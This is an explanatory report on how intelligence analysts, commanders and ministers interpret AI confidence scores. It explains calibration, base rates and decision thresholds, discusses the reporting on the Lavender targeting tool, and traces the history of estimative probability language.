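# How Intelligence Analysts and Decision-Makers Read AI Confidence Scores and Uncertainty Displays

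## Who reads AI confidence information in intelligence work

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1, or a label based on that number, that an artificial intelligence (AI) model attaches to an output. A transcription tool may attach one to each word it transcribes, and an image tool to each object it marks in a photograph. Users can see the score as a bare number, a label such as "high", a graph, a range drawn around an estimate or a hedged sentence, all of which are uncertainty displays. Intelligence services use these tools to sort and interpret the material they collect, and the results pass from technicians and analysts to military commanders, ministers and presidents, who must decide how much weight to give them.

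Most of these people never see the score. For example, an image tool might scan satellite photographs of a border region, draw a box around one vehicle and label it "missile launcher, 0.87". Only the imagery specialist who opens the photograph sees the box and the number. A few days later, an analyst writing about the country's missile forces reads that imagery shows a possible launcher at the site. The minister reads that the country is "highly likely" to have moved missiles towards the border. The score contributed to both statements.

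### From collection to the decision-maker

Intelligence services exist because decision-makers cannot go and look for themselves. In *AI and expertise*, the counterintelligence analyst William Martin (a pen name) says that decision-makers delegate both observation and interpretation to these services. For example, a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missile systems in person, so the service photographs them by satellite.

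*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for two UK intelligence bodies, divides intelligence work into four functions. Tasking sets out what the government needs to know. The intelligence agencies then collect material, assessment bodies analyse it and judge what it means, and decision-makers receive the finished product. This sequence is a simplification, since all four can run at once. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that this overlap should be the normal way of working.

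Single-source processing comes between collection and assessment. Specialists turn one kind of raw material into something others can read: linguists transcribe and translate intercepted calls, and imagery analysts work out what a photograph shows. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Australian intelligence organisations*, Australia has separate organisations for human sources, signals and imagery, and their output counts as "raw" or "unassessed" until an assessment agency combines it with media reports, diplomatic reporting and other information.

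All-source analysts combine the information. In the UK, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) and their team set the standards for this work. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023) uses "all-source" to mean that analysts use all available information, secret and non-secret. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes such assessments for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council, compares analysis to finding and fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the picture when some of the pieces are missing. Senior officials on the Joint Intelligence Committee review and endorse the assessments so that ministers receive an agreed view.

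AI outputs can enter this path at collection or at processing. Hughes and colleagues write that in either case, all-source analysts have to put the output in context and make sure that decision-makers hear about its limits. The best-known American example is Maven, a set of image-recognition tools at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite and other imagery. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Maven also sends its detections to other platforms, so the person viewing a detection may not work closely with the people who built or tuned the model. In signals intelligence, the US National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts sift very large data sets, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to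 help analysts sift vast data troves*.

AI is also moving into the later stages. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports a speech by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, on tools that will help draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards. Key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment and usually contain the probability words, so these tools would work on the sentences that decision-makers read. Ellis also said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and says that no human took part in writing it.

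Some AI products reach decision-makers without passing through an analyst. In 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that his agency was circulating products that no human had handled and marking them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the marking shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. Whitworth wanted combat commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. His public description does not mention a score or an error rate, which a reader would need to judge how often such products are wrong.

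### Three readers

The specialist works with the tool directly and sees the most. In the launcher case, this person has the photograph as well as the box, the label and the 0.87. Specialists can zoom in, compare last week's picture of the same spot, and remember that the tool tends to confuse launchers with fuel trucks. How much they check depends on how much time they have. Whitworth said Army leaders wanted units using Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour in choosing and dismissing targets (Breaking Defense, 2025), which is one every 3.6 seconds for the unit as a whole. The number of service members using Maven also quadrupled in a year (Defense One, 2025), and it is unlikely that most of the newcomers have an imagery analyst's training.

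All-source analysts usually see an AI tool's output second-hand, in a report that draws on it. The report may include the tool's confidence score, or an imagery specialist may already have turned the score into a word such as "possible". In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) describes these analysts as consumers of AI outputs who do not operate the tools. Ellison argues, without survey evidence, that most of them already use information that AI has helped to collect or process, and that many lack the concepts to judge what the tools are doing. Ellison also usefully distinguishes two kinds of output. Some tools speed up work that a person could do, such as finding a vehicle in a photograph, and a doubtful analyst can ask a colleague to look at the picture. Others find patterns that no person would have found unaided, for example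 in two years of vehicle movements across a region. There may be no human result to compare with these patterns, so the analyst depends far more on whatever the tool reports about its own uncertainty.

PHIA expects a proficient UK analyst to identify each source's weaknesses and adjust statements of probability and confidence to account for them. An analyst who receives only the words "possible launcher" cannot easily do this for an image tool, because the analyst cannot tell whether the doubt came from the model, the specialist or cloud cover.

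The decision-maker is a minister, a senior official or a commander, and typically sees a sentence with a probability word in it. Hughes and colleagues write that such readers in the UK are short of time and are expected to take confidence ratings at face value. One official told them that a report has failed if its reader needs any skill to interpret it. The reasoning behind the sentence mostly stays with the analyst. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* complains that finished intelligence in general omits the alternative explanations the analyst considered and the biases of the sources.

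Commanders do not always fit this description. The UK government's military doctrine, *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, treats commanders at all levels as users of intelligence, and a commander using Maven may read both raw detections and a written assessment on the same day.

The question being answered changes along with the amount of detail. The 0.87 is about whether one vehicle in one photograph is a launcher, while the minister's sentence is about what a country has done. To get from one to the other, the analyst has to consider whether the vehicle might be a decoy, whether it carries missiles, whether it was there last month and what other sources report. The tool could be right about the vehicle while the judgement about the country is wrong, or the other way round. So the minister is not reading the tool's score in words, even though the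 official UK scale of probability words places 0.87 within "highly likely".

### Likelihood, confidence and reliance

Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, or that an event has happened, is happening or will happen. Analytic confidence is a rating of how sound the basis for a judgement is. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) distinguishes the two and requires analysts to consider both. An analyst might call the missile move "highly likely" from one photograph, or from photographs, intercepts and a well-placed human source. The likelihood could be the same, but the second judgement is better supported and a new report is less likely to overturn it. A model's "confidence score" is closer to a likelihood than to analytic confidence.

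Trust is an attitude, so it also differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of following a tool's advice. CIMSEC's *Trustable AI*, an article on naval intelligence, uses a definition of trust from experimental psychology, the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A specialist may distrust the tool and still pass on its detections because there is no time to do anything else.

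Over-reliance means following a tool's advice when it is wrong, as when the specialist reports a launcher that turns out to be a fuel truck. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the specialist dismisses the box and a real launcher goes unreported. Fluent text may make over-reliance more likely. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

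Calibrated reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is hard even when the tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If 100 boxes carry a score of 0.87 from such a tool, about 87 contain launchers and 13 do not. A specialist who accepts every box makes about 13 mistakes, all of them over-reliance. A specialist who accepts 87 boxes at random to match the score does worse, accepting about 11 wrong boxes and rejecting about 11 right ones. Doing better requires other information, such as a second photograph or knowledge of the site, because the specialist cannot tell from the score alone which boxes are wrong. At most, the score can show where to direct that extra effort. The two kinds of mistake also differ in the harm they do, which depends on what follows. A false launcher that leads to another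 satellite pass wastes some time, while one that leads to an air strike may kill people.

### Understanding, trust and better decisions

Studies of uncertainty displays examine at least three different outcomes, namely whether readers understand the display, whether they trust the tool more because of it, and whether they make better decisions. It is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another. In the launcher case, a researcher could test understanding by asking people how many of 100 boxes marked 0.87 contain launchers. The researcher could measure trust with something like a rating scale, or by asking people whether they would use the tool again. To test decisions, the researcher needs photographs for which the truth is known, and must count the mistakes people make with and without the score.

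Understanding or trusting a confidence score is different from using it well. A specialist may understand the score perfectly but, at 3.6 seconds a box, still accept everything. Another may have no idea what 0.87 means but make fewer mistakes by checking the low-scoring boxes first. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes several experiments that show why the distinction matters. In one, by Reyes and colleagues, a continuous display of uncertainty increased trust among 58% of the participants who initially had a negative view of AI, but this doesn't show whether the tool deserved more trust. In another, by Salimzadeh and colleagues, people relied more on an AI system when tasks were complex and uncertain, yet their reliance was less appropriate than on simpler tasks. Their trust varied less with the task than their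 behaviour did, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed much of the change.

AI confidence information may also pass through a chain of readers. Dorton (2022) notes in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that research on trust in AI has looked almost exclusively at one user and one tool, although a person's trust can depend on how other people use the system. The minister who reads about missiles on the border has probably never seen the image tool. The minister trusts the analyst, who trusts the imagery specialist, who may or may not trust the tool's output.

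### Why public evidence is thin

Much of what a researcher would want to know is secret. Hughes and colleagues call their subject under-researched, and they leave out UK assessment bodies' progress with AI because an unclassified report could not discuss it. NGA's public account of Maven describes what the tool does but not what scores, if any, its users see.

Analysts are also scarce. The UK profession has just over 1,700 members across government, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, so an experiment with 170 of them would need a tenth of the profession. In the United States, Dreslin and Baweja concluded in July 2025 that it was still unclear how analysts interpret the uncertainty that AI models report. They planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them sample outputs, but the study did not yet have ethical approval.

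Researchers therefore often study people who are easier to recruit, such as students or members of the public. The work that Dreslin and Baweja review includes experiments with lay decision-makers, a study of experts who label medical data, and a study of 566 ChatGPT users. Such studies can reveal a lot about how people generally read a percentage or a graph, but less about someone who is trained to doubt sources, has used the same tool every day for a year, and has their name on the report. That person might rely on a wrong score less than a student would, or might no longer look at the scores.

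## How a confidence score is made and what it means

Whether analysts lose anything by ignoring a tool's scores depends on what the scores measure. The 0.87 beside the launcher looks like an 87% chance that the label is right. The actual chance may be close to 87% or far from it, because the score is calculated without checking how often the tool is right.

### From raw outputs to a score

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose the image tool has three classes: launcher, fuel truck and other vehicle. For each vehicle, the tool's neural network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. For the vehicle at the border site, the logits might be 4.0 for launcher, 1.9 for fuel truck and 0.4 for other vehicle.

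The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. With K classes and logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the softmax value for class k is:

exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The three exponentials in the example are 54.6, 6.7 and 1.5, and their sum is 62.8. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The tool labels the vehicle a launcher because that class has the largest value, and reports 0.87 as its confidence score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe this as the typical way to derive a score from a classifier. (A language model may instead write out a percentage as part of its text.)

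This formula turns any set of logits into numbers that look like probabilities, even the logits of a network that has learned nothing. Doubling the logits for the same photograph would leave the label unchanged but raise the score to 0.98. The formula also makes the scores for the listed classes add up to 1. If the tool draws a box around a shed, it still scores the shed as a launcher, a fuel truck and other vehicle, and one of those scores may be high. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that such scores obey the basic rules of probability but are not guaranteed to match how often the network is right. In its example of a network that recognises vehicles in images, the raw scores were too close to 0 and 1.

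Training pushes the scores towards real probabilities, but only part of the way. Developers usually adjust a network to reduce the negative log-likelihood, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the score the network gave to the correct class. If that score is 0.87, the penalty is 0.14, and if it is 0.02, the penalty is 3.9. With unlimited data, the average penalty would be lowest if the scores matched the true probabilities. Real training sets are limited, and a large network can learn to classify almost every image in them correctly. After that, as Guo and colleagues explain, training reduces the penalty further by raising the scores. The network then gives similarly high scores to new images, on which it makes more mistakes.

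### Calibration, accuracy and separation

Calibration has an exact definition. Write Ŷ for the class that the tool predicts, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence score. The tool is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A tool is well calibrated if, of all the outputs it gives a score of p, a fraction p are right. Calibration describes a large group of outputs, so nobody can check it on one box in one photograph. It also depends on both the tool and the source of the images, so the same tool may be well calibrated on images of one country's roads and badly calibrated on another's.

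Accuracy is the fraction of all outputs that are right, and a tool can gain accuracy while its calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same collection of small photographs. The larger network was right more often, but its average score was far above its accuracy, while the smaller network's average score was close to its accuracy. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in newer models. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of a standard set of photographs correctly, against 81.8% for an older model, but was worse calibrated because its scores were too low. Hughes and colleagues say the body that produces an assessment is responsible for evaluating technical measures such as a tool's accuracy and error rates. The body could not determine from those two figures whether outputs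 scored 0.87 are right 87% of the time.

Separation, which statisticians usually call discrimination, is the ability to give right outputs higher scores than wrong ones. A tool that is right half the time and gives 0.99 to every right output and 0.98 to every wrong one has perfect separation but terrible calibration. A tool that is also right half the time but gives every output 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which boxes to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that report the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is, for every input. A specialist who has time to check 20 boxes out of 100 mainly needs separation. An all-source analyst who has to weigh the detection against an intercepted call also needs calibration, to know how much a given score is worth.

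### Measuring the error

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the outputs into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction of right outputs, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more outputs more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |fraction right in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a tester runs the image tool on photographs whose contents are known and gets 1,000 launcher detections, each with one of three scores.

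| Score | Detections | Correct | Fraction correct | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 0.69 | | | **0.07** |

An error of 0.07 means that the scores are off by seven percentage points on average, but this average is little help in judging a particular box. A score of 0.7 from this tool is exactly right, while the 500 boxes scored 0.9 include 100 mistakes instead of the expected 50. Testers can show the three groups separately in a calibration plot, a graph of stated probability against observed frequency.

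The expected calibration error also does not show whether a tool is overconfident or underconfident. If 120 of the 200 detections in the bottom group had been correct instead of 80, the tool would have been underconfident in that group and overconfident at 0.9, but the error would still be 0.07. The error also depends on how the tester divides the detections into bins. With 120 correct in the bottom group, a tester who put all 1,000 detections in one bin would compare an average score of 0.76 with an accuracy of 0.73 and report an error of only 0.03.

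A tool can even have an expected calibration error of zero while being uninformative, as it would if it gave all 1,000 detections in the table a score of 0.69. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, relies mainly on other measures, including the Brier score. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The tool in the table gets 0.198, which is better than the 0.214 for a tool that always reports 0.69, even though its expected calibration error is worse.

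When applied to a list of detections, neither measure counts the launchers that the tool missed. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed vehicle has no box and therefore no score. The review adds that correct non-detections are also hard to count, since nobody can say how many non-objects an empty image contains. An analyst who hears that a tool is well calibrated therefore learns only about the parts of the photograph where it drew boxes.

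### Temperature scaling and unfamiliar data

Developers can often repair a miscalibrated classifier without retraining it. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides every logit by a single number T before applying softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence score and a T below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the launcher's logits become 2.0, 0.95 and 0.2, and its score falls from 0.87 to 0.66. The largest logit is still the largest, so the label and the accuracy do not change. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled images they kept out of training.

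This works well on familiar data. On the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Hekler and colleagues reduced ConvNeXt's from 0.094 to 0.016. But the method assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the images used to fit T come from the same distribution as the images the tool later processes. An intelligence service has little control over whether this holds. Its tool may meet a new sensor, a different season, camouflage, or a vehicle the opponent has repainted in response to a recent air strike.

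Lehmann and colleagues tested how degraded images affect models made for satellite and aerial imagery. They put a simple classifier on top of each of 16 models and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five grades of severity. At the third grade of cloud, average accuracy across four image collections fell from 0.84 to 0.34, while confidence scores fell much less. Among the models pretrained on satellite and aerial images, the expected calibration error rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.400 under cloud. With temperature scaling, the error under cloud was 0.403. The researchers had fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, as a developer without cloudy examples would have to.

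Lehmann and colleagues tested whether users could avoid mistakes by setting aside the outputs with the lowest scores. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the images got worse, because many of the mistakes had high scores. Among other remedies, averaging five classifiers helped only partly, and replacing the simple classifier with a more elaborate statistical one roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

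The study used artificial clouds and general tasks, such as naming the type of land in a picture, so its figures should not be applied to missile launchers. A specialist would also notice a cloud, but an all-source analyst who receives only the confidence score would not, and sensor noise can be hard for anyone to see. Developers also do worryingly little testing of this kind. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers presenting models for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported a calibration measure.

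Results were better on everyday photographs, where Hekler and colleagues found that the calibration error of newer models often fell as the images were corrupted. These models started out underconfident, and corruption raises scores relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence. For one model, EVA, calibration error at the highest level of corruption was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. Unfamiliar data pushed scores in the same direction in both studies, but the models started with different levels of confidence relative to their accuracy.

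No known method fully solves the problem of keeping confidence scores calibrated on unfamiliar data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared methods on eight tasks and found that those designed for unfamiliar data were not necessarily much better than simple ones, and that methods that improved calibration on unfamiliar data often worsened it on familiar data. The obvious solution is to recalibrate on labelled images from the field. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, describes recalibration without such labels as difficult. The labels are particularly hard for intelligence services to get, because someone would have to know which vehicles really were launchers, and the opponent is trying to hide that.

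### Base rates

A score can lose its meaning even if every vehicle looks the same as it did in testing. The thing sought is often far more common in test sets than in the field, because a developer needs plenty of launchers to measure performance on them. Suppose half of the test images contain a launcher and the tool is well calibrated on them, so 90% of the images with a launcher score of 0.9 contain one. If the service then uses the tool to search a region where only one image in 100 contains a launcher, far fewer than 90% of the images that score 0.9 will contain one.

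The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs when the statement is true than when it is false. In the test set, the odds were 1 to 1 before the evidence and 9 to 1 after it, so a score of 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9. In the region, the odds before the evidence are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%.

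Counting images gives the same answer. If 9% of images with a launcher and 1% of images without one get a score of 0.9, a test set with 5,000 of each will have 450 launchers and 50 false alarms at that score, so 90% of the images scored 0.9 contain a launcher. Among 10,000 images from the region, 100 contain a launcher and 9,900 do not. At the same rates, 9 images with a launcher and 99 without one get a score of 0.9, so about 8% of the images with that score contain a launcher.

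If one image in ten contained a launcher, the answer would be 50%, and if one in 1,000 did, it would be just under 1%. If one image in 100 contained a launcher, the specialist would need a score of about 0.999 to be 90% sure of one. A tool that rounds scores to two decimal places would show this as 1.00.

The calculation assumes that launchers and non-launchers look the same in the region as in the test set. If the region is full of fuel trucks and the test set was not, the likelihood ratio will be lower than 9 and the true figure below 8%. If the region is mostly empty desert, false alarms may be rarer and the figure higher. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats changes in how common the classes are and changes in what the inputs look like as separate problems with separate corrections, but both may happen together in the field.

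An analyst who wants to adjust a score therefore needs to know the mix of images on which the developers calibrated it. If they used a representative sample from the region itself, the score already reflects the base rate, and adjusting again would be a mistake. The analyst also needs an estimate of how common launchers are there, which may be the question the government has asked. Even a rough estimate helps. An analyst who thinks that between one image in 500 and one in 50 contains a launcher can work out that a score of 0.9 means a 2% to 16% chance of a launcher, far below 90%.

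### Similarity scores

Some tools report numbers that are not meant as probabilities. A face-matching system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and computes how close two lists are. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the resulting similarity score as a measure of the "sameness of identity" of the people in the two images. If a system reports distances, where a smaller number means a closer match, NIST reverses the sign. Lecture slides by Grother, a specialist in testing face recognition, give an example score of 3.142, which is hard to mistake for a probability. Misreading is more likely when a vendor rescales the scores to run from 0 to 100, because "92" then looks like a 92% chance of a match.

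A similarity score depends only on the two images, but the chance that they show the same person also depends on how often different people get a score that high and how likely the person being searched for was to be in the database. Suppose one in a million pairs of different people scores above 92. A search of 1.6 million faces would produce 1.6 false candidates on average, and a search of 12 million would produce 12. The true match will probably be on the list with them if the person is in the database. Otherwise, every candidate is wrong, although the scores may look the same.

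Those two database sizes come from an annex to NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), which examines how the scores on candidate lists vary with sex and race. Where scores vary, the same similarity score can be stronger evidence about a person from one group than about a person from another.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested a system that police use to compare photographs of unknown people with a reference database. The operator of such a search can set the number of top matches it returns and the minimum similarity score. If the minimum is low, the search returns a full list even when the right person is not in the database. The Home Office says a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match. This treats the matches as leads, which is a reasonable use of a similarity score.

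### Choosing a threshold

Someone eventually has to act on a detection or leave it alone, and this requires a threshold. In the simplest case the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right decision. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average, because it is a mistake only when there is no launcher. Not acting costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

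(1 − p) × F < p × M, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

For another satellite pass, a miss might be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/20, or 0.05. For an air strike on a vehicle with people living nearby, a false alarm might be 19 times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 0.95. The vehicle with an 8% chance of being a launcher therefore warrants another pass but not a strike. These ratios are invented, and test data can't supply the real ones because they are judgements about how bad each mistake is. According to Grother's slides, the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy.

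The p in this rule has to be a real probability. If commanders apply the 0.95 threshold to the raw score in the region where one image in 100 contains a launcher, a vehicle that scores exactly 0.95 has about a 16% chance of being a launcher. A threshold that worked in testing may also let through too few detections in the field. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies in which researchers fixed the thresholds of object detectors on familiar images and then applied the same thresholds to different images. It concludes that neither approach guarantees any particular rate of misses. In one study, missed objects were the detector's main error.

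Moving a threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and the two kinds often affect different people. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes such a case. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that their face-search system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about getting fewer leads.

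Many tools apply a threshold before anyone sees the output and show only a yes or a no. Suppose the tool in the table above shows only boxes that score above 0.6. The specialist sees 800 identical boxes, of which 610, or 76%, are right, but can't tell the 500 that are right 80% of the time from the 300 that are right 70% of the time. The tool also hides the 200 boxes that scored 0.5, along with the 80 launchers in them. An officer planning satellite passes would want to see those 200, and an officer planning strikes would want a much higher threshold, but neither can recover the scores from a yes or a no.

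The all-source analyst is hurt most when the image tool reports only "yes", because that analyst has to combine the detection with other evidence. Suppose the service also intercepts a call that is nine times as likely if the launcher is there as if it is not. If the call and the photograph are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by 9 for the photograph and by 9 again for the call, which gives 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. With only a "yes", the analyst would have to use the average strength of all detections above the threshold, and would treat a very strong detection and a marginal one alike.

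### The Lavender case

The best-known reporting on how commanders set such a threshold concerns Lavender, a tool the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, alleges that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. One officer said the army attacked "at a lower threshold" on days when it ran short of targets. He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed depending on where the army set the threshold. Under the cost rule, a shortage of targets would justify a lower threshold only if misses had become more harmful or false alarms less harmful.

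According to the magazine, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate had applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly. But the 90% was an average for everyone above the threshold at the time. If people with higher ratings were more likely to be members, those just above the threshold were less likely than average to be members, and lowering it each time would have added people who were less likely still. The 90% also depends on what counts as affiliation. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers. A rating can be well calibrated for "affiliated with Hamas" in that loose sense and still greatly overstate the chance that someone is a fighter.

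Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an Israeli officer's presentation about a tool that it believes is Lavender or a closely related system. Developers trained the tool on data about known militants and many people whose status was unconfirmed. A model trained this way can rank people by how closely they resemble the known militants. To convert that resemblance into a probability that someone is a militant, its developers would need a separate estimate of how common militants are in the population.

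The Israeli military rejects much of this. Its statement (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, and says that nobody may identify a person as a target solely because they are in it. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF also said that it does not use any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

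In December 2024 The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the system, reported that Lavender did produce a percentage score. It also reported that analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that troops sometimes attacked without any corroboration. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) judges that the early accounts of officers approving strikes within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The Post's reporting that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours partly supports the paper. But its accounts of missing corroboration, and of periods when the only check was that the target was male, are closer to the magazine's version.

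In both accounts, commanders' rules about corroboration mattered as much as the score. In the launcher example, one independent source raised the probability from 8% to 45%, and a rule that drops such a source loses that kind of gain. Senior commanders may not have been able to allow for this. Former officials told the Post that reports to these commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

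## Probability words and numbers

Intelligence services state probabilities in a standard vocabulary called estimative language, which includes terms such as "likely" and "highly unlikely". Decision-makers read these terms in place of a score. Services standardised the vocabulary because analysts and their readers had been using the same ordinary words to mean very different things.

### From "serious possibility" to official scales

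In March 1951 the CIA's estimates office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the estimators, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

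Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings. They began by attaching odds to 11 phrases, but decided that intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their final chart had five steps:

- "almost certain": 93%, give or take about 6 points
- "probable": 75%, give or take about 12
- "chances about even": 50%, give or take about 10
- "probably not": 30%, give or take about 10
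- "almost certainly not": 7%, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and did not allow adjectives such as "serious" before it. The chart never became official. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that it gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. David Wark's companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

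Kent also found that photo-interpreters, the imagery analysts of his day, used the same words for higher probabilities than he did. They called a site's function "possible" when it was more likely than the others they had considered, and "probable" when the others looked quite doubtful. Kent judged that their "possible" matched his "probable", and their "probable" matched his "almost certain". An all-source analyst today could misread "possible launcher" in the same way if the imagery specialist uses "possible" differently.

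Analysts' vocabulary for probability stayed varied for decades. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts used 170 different phrases to express the chance that a spinner would stop on red. Dhami also cites a review of 379 declassified US intelligence estimates written between 1964 and 1994, only 4% of which expressed uncertainty in numbers.

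Official scales appeared in the mid-2000s, partly in response to the invasion of Iraq and the misleading intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that preceded it. The early US scale ranked its terms without giving them numbers (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015, *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, added numbers in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). In the UK, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) published the current version of its Probability Yardstick in March 2025.

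| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
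| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The US scale has not changed since 2015. ODNI has amended the directive, ICD 203, but the amendments concern annual training and the role of the analytic ombuds, an official who handles complaints about objectivity. In 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still included ICD 203, and the Federation of American Scientists still listed it under its 2015 date.

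At least one former US analyst wants a new probability scale. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* proposes four steps instead of seven and argues that four are easier to weigh. The analyst, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework. Four steps might well be easier to apply, but each word would cover an even wider range of probabilities.

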